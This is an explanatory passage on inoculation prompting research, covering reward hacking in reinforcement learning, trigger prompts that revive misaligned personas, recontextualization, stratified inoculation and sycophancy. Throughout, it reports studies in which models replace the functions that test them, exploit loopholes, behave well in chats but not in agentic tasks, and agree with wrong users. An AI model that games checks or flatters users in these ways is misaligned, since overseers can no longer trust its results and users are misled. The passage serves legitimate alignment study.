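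Inoculated models also had triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", then led the trained model to give misaligned answers, but did not have this effect on the original model.

Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary training examples with 90 unusually formatted ones in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs. Restoring the prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100 per cent. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so the shared words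 apparently mattered more than the meaning. But after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

### A model's own answers and reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has written itself, often after writing out its reasoning. The experiments above used answers from other sources, without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested each difference separately, while still training models by imitation. They trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for such answers, then used the same prompt with unrelated questions.

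| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers with the training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | another model, with its reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, prompts that only resembled the training prompt no longer caused misalignment. The same method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so developers cannot rely on it.

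Including the reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation, such as the user wanting a wrong answer. But about four fifths of DeepSeek's improvement appeared even with the reasoning deleted. The answers may have been different when the other model reasoned first, and the training data still contained the empty markers around the deleted reasoning.

### Inoculation with rewards

A model trained with rewards may find a way to pass a program's check without doing the task, which is called **reward hacking**. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained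 on some agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering. In this safety training, a model that behaved well only in chats would have earned the same rewards as one that behaved well everywhere.

Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in tests without that instruction. But when MacDiarmid and colleagues added the instruction to finished transcripts and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tasks. This fits the finding that inoculation leaves more of the unwanted behaviour when a model learns from answers it did not write under the training prompt. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

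A reward can strengthen a hack only after the model has produced it. For the simple learner with a reward of 1 and a baseline of zero, the average update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its current probability of hacking, compared with 1 − *p* under imitation. Suppose the model hacks 0.1 per cent of the time by default and 50 per cent of the time with an inoculation prompt. The prompt makes the first updates about 250 times as large, so the model learns to hack much sooner. However, when it reaches 95 per cent with the prompt, it hacks on only about 0.4 per cent of tasks without it. The prompt therefore protects very well if the model would have discovered the hack anyway. If it would not have, the prompt does slight harm by raising the rate of unprompted hacking from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent.

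Two later studies tested whether inoculation stops hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.3-70B coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned, but inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw no clear benefit from inoculation in Olmo-7B. The model learned to hack soonest when it was asked to in the prompt, which is consistent with the calculation. But even without inoculation, hacking did not reliably cause misalignment in their experiments, so any benefit would be hard to detect.

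Other studies measured whether the hacking itself continued without the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly every time with the prompt and almost never without it. *Steering RL Training* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B programming problems in which it could replace the function that tested its answers. The model hacked, or tried to, 0.09 per cent of the time before training, and hacked 79 per cent of the time after ordinary training. With inoculation, some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost as much as after ordinary training. The inoculation prompt that reduced hacking the most also lowered coding performance the most.

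| Study | What it measured without the training prompt | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | wider misalignment | 75–90% lower |
| Jose and Stastny | wider misalignment | close to models that never hacked |
| Golechha and colleagues | wider misalignment | no clear benefit |
| *Countdown-Code* | hacking | almost eliminated |
| *Steering RL Training* | hacking | incomplete and highly variable |

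*Steering RL Training* also compared penalising detected hacks with leaving them out of training. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced hacking to about zero, while exclusion reduced it only to 0.9 per cent. Across all the detectors, hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four of the runs that used exclusion and one of the runs that used penalties. Similarly, the policy learner described earlier needed a lower reward for acting at the wrong time than for holding back. However, when the detector was inaccurate, penalties damaged coding ability more than exclusion did.

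A developer cannot always add a prompt to later training, so Jose and Stastny tried teaching the prompt's message in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates designed to undermine it. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than reward-hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. Other documents, which linked hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, did influence what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

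### Recontextualization

Ordinary inoculation in reinforcement learning uses the same prompt when the model writes its answers and when it learns from them. **Recontextualization**, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses different prompts for the two steps. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then replaces that prompt with one that permits it and trains the model on the same answers.

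Suppose a model hacks 5 per cent of the time when told not to and 60 per cent of the time when told it may. Inoculation would start with a batch in which 60 per cent of the answers were hacks, while recontextualization would start with 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent would be examples of honest work under a prompt that allowed cheating, so the model would also be trained not to hack when given that prompt. Anthropic reports that Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by changing prompts in this way during reinforcement learning.

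### Narrowing or closing the trigger

Ordinary inoculation attaches the same prompt to every training example, so the data has no examples of how the model should behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add such examples through stratified inoculation prompting. Examples with the unwanted trait keep the inoculation prompt. Examples known to be free of the trait get a variety of other prompts, some neutral or irrelevant and some telling the model not to show it.

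The method used only 250 safe examples, repeated to make up a quarter of the 5,000 training examples. On average over five setups, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the resulting models showed it no more often than models trained only on safe examples. They also retained the useful trait better than models trained with ordinary inoculation. Giving all the safe examples the same neutral prompt reduced the unwanted trait only modestly, so varying the prompts mattered.

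Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that leaving the inoculation prompt off a contaminated example taught the model the trait in ordinary contexts, while adding the prompt to a safe example did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is contaminated is therefore better off inoculating it. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered the trait, however. The study tested only imitation.

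Gautam and Shah (2026) used consistency training to try to remove the trigger after inoculation. They collected about 200 of the model's own answers without the training prompt, then trained it to give the same answers with the prompt present. In three models inoculated against reckless advice on extreme sports, the rate of misaligned answers under the training prompt fell from 28.9–40.4 per cent to nearly zero. Ordinary extra training on 200 examples helped less. Consistency training also worked on paraphrases of the prompt, but a direct instruction to be malicious and evil still caused some misalignment in models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

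Africa and Holmes kept the trigger but made it impossible to type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained it, with about a thousand pairs of answers, to stand for the unwanted trait. They used the token as the inoculation prompt, then deleted it before testing the model as users would encounter it. When Qwen had been trained on the extreme-sports data and was given an English request for dangerous advice, 32 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with 0.1 per cent after training with the token. The trait returned when the researchers put the token back, so the model had kept the trait but users had no ordinary way to elicit it. An automated search that used the models' weights found text that revived part of the trait in two of the three models.

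Deleting the trait itself can also remove useful behaviour. Africa and Holmes compared their token method with one that stores what the model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters, which the developer later removes. The removal method usually left less of the unwanted trait, but on the extreme-sports data Gemma kept a useful habit, giving historical background, in only 13 per cent of answers, compared with 89 per cent with the token. The comparison went the other way for OLMo, which lost much of this habit when trained with the token.

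### Why less agreement is not the same as correction

The token did not help with harassment and did little for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Making a prompt unreachable cannot help with a trait that appears without any prompt. Qwen agreed with wrong answers 29.8 per cent of the time with no inoculation, 27.4 per cent with the token and 17.7 per cent with stratified prompts.

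Even a large fall in agreement with false answers can be misleading, because the model may still not correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested 16 inoculation prompts, each in two positions, on problems about greatest common divisors. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points for individual prompts. Yet models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 per cent of responses in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's false answer.

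Wichers and colleagues reported success on a similar task, but they measured how often models confirmed a wrong answer, and that rate also falls when a model merely becomes evasive. The user was always right in their training data, so a model could learn to agree or to solve problems, but it never saw an example of telling a user that an answer was wrong.
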